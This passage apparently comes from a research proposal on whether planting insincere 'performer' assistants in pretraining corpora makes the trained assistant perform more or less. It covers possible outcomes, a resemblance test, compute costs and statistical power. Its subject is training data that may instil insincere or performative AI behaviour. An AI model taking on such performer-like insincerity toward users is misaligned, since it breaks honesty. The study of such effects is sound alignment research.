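| All the assistants behave alike | Post-training outweighs the proportion |
| More performers in the text produce an assistant that performs less | Clearer examples make the behaviour easier to train away |

To test resemblance, the researchers could add two more corpora, each with 50% planted performers. In one, the performers would be polite advisers and the sincere helpers would be gruff neighbours. In the other, the performers would be gruff neighbours and the sincere helpers would be polite advisers. If the two corpora produced different assistants, an unweighted count would be inadequate.

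Training three models on each of five corpora would take about 300,000 hours on H100 GPUs, since each full run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000. Adding the passages only in the last 9% of training could reduce the total to roughly 45,000 hours, because all the models could share a single run of the earlier training. But text about badly behaved AI had the opposite effect when it was added late rather than spread throughout training, so the researchers should still do full runs for at least the 10% and 90% corpora.

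An experiment with three models per corpus would detect only fairly large differences. If the rate of performer-like behaviour typically varied by 5 percentage points between models trained on the same corpus, the true difference between two corpora would have to be about 11 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten models per corpus, a difference of about 6 points would be enough.
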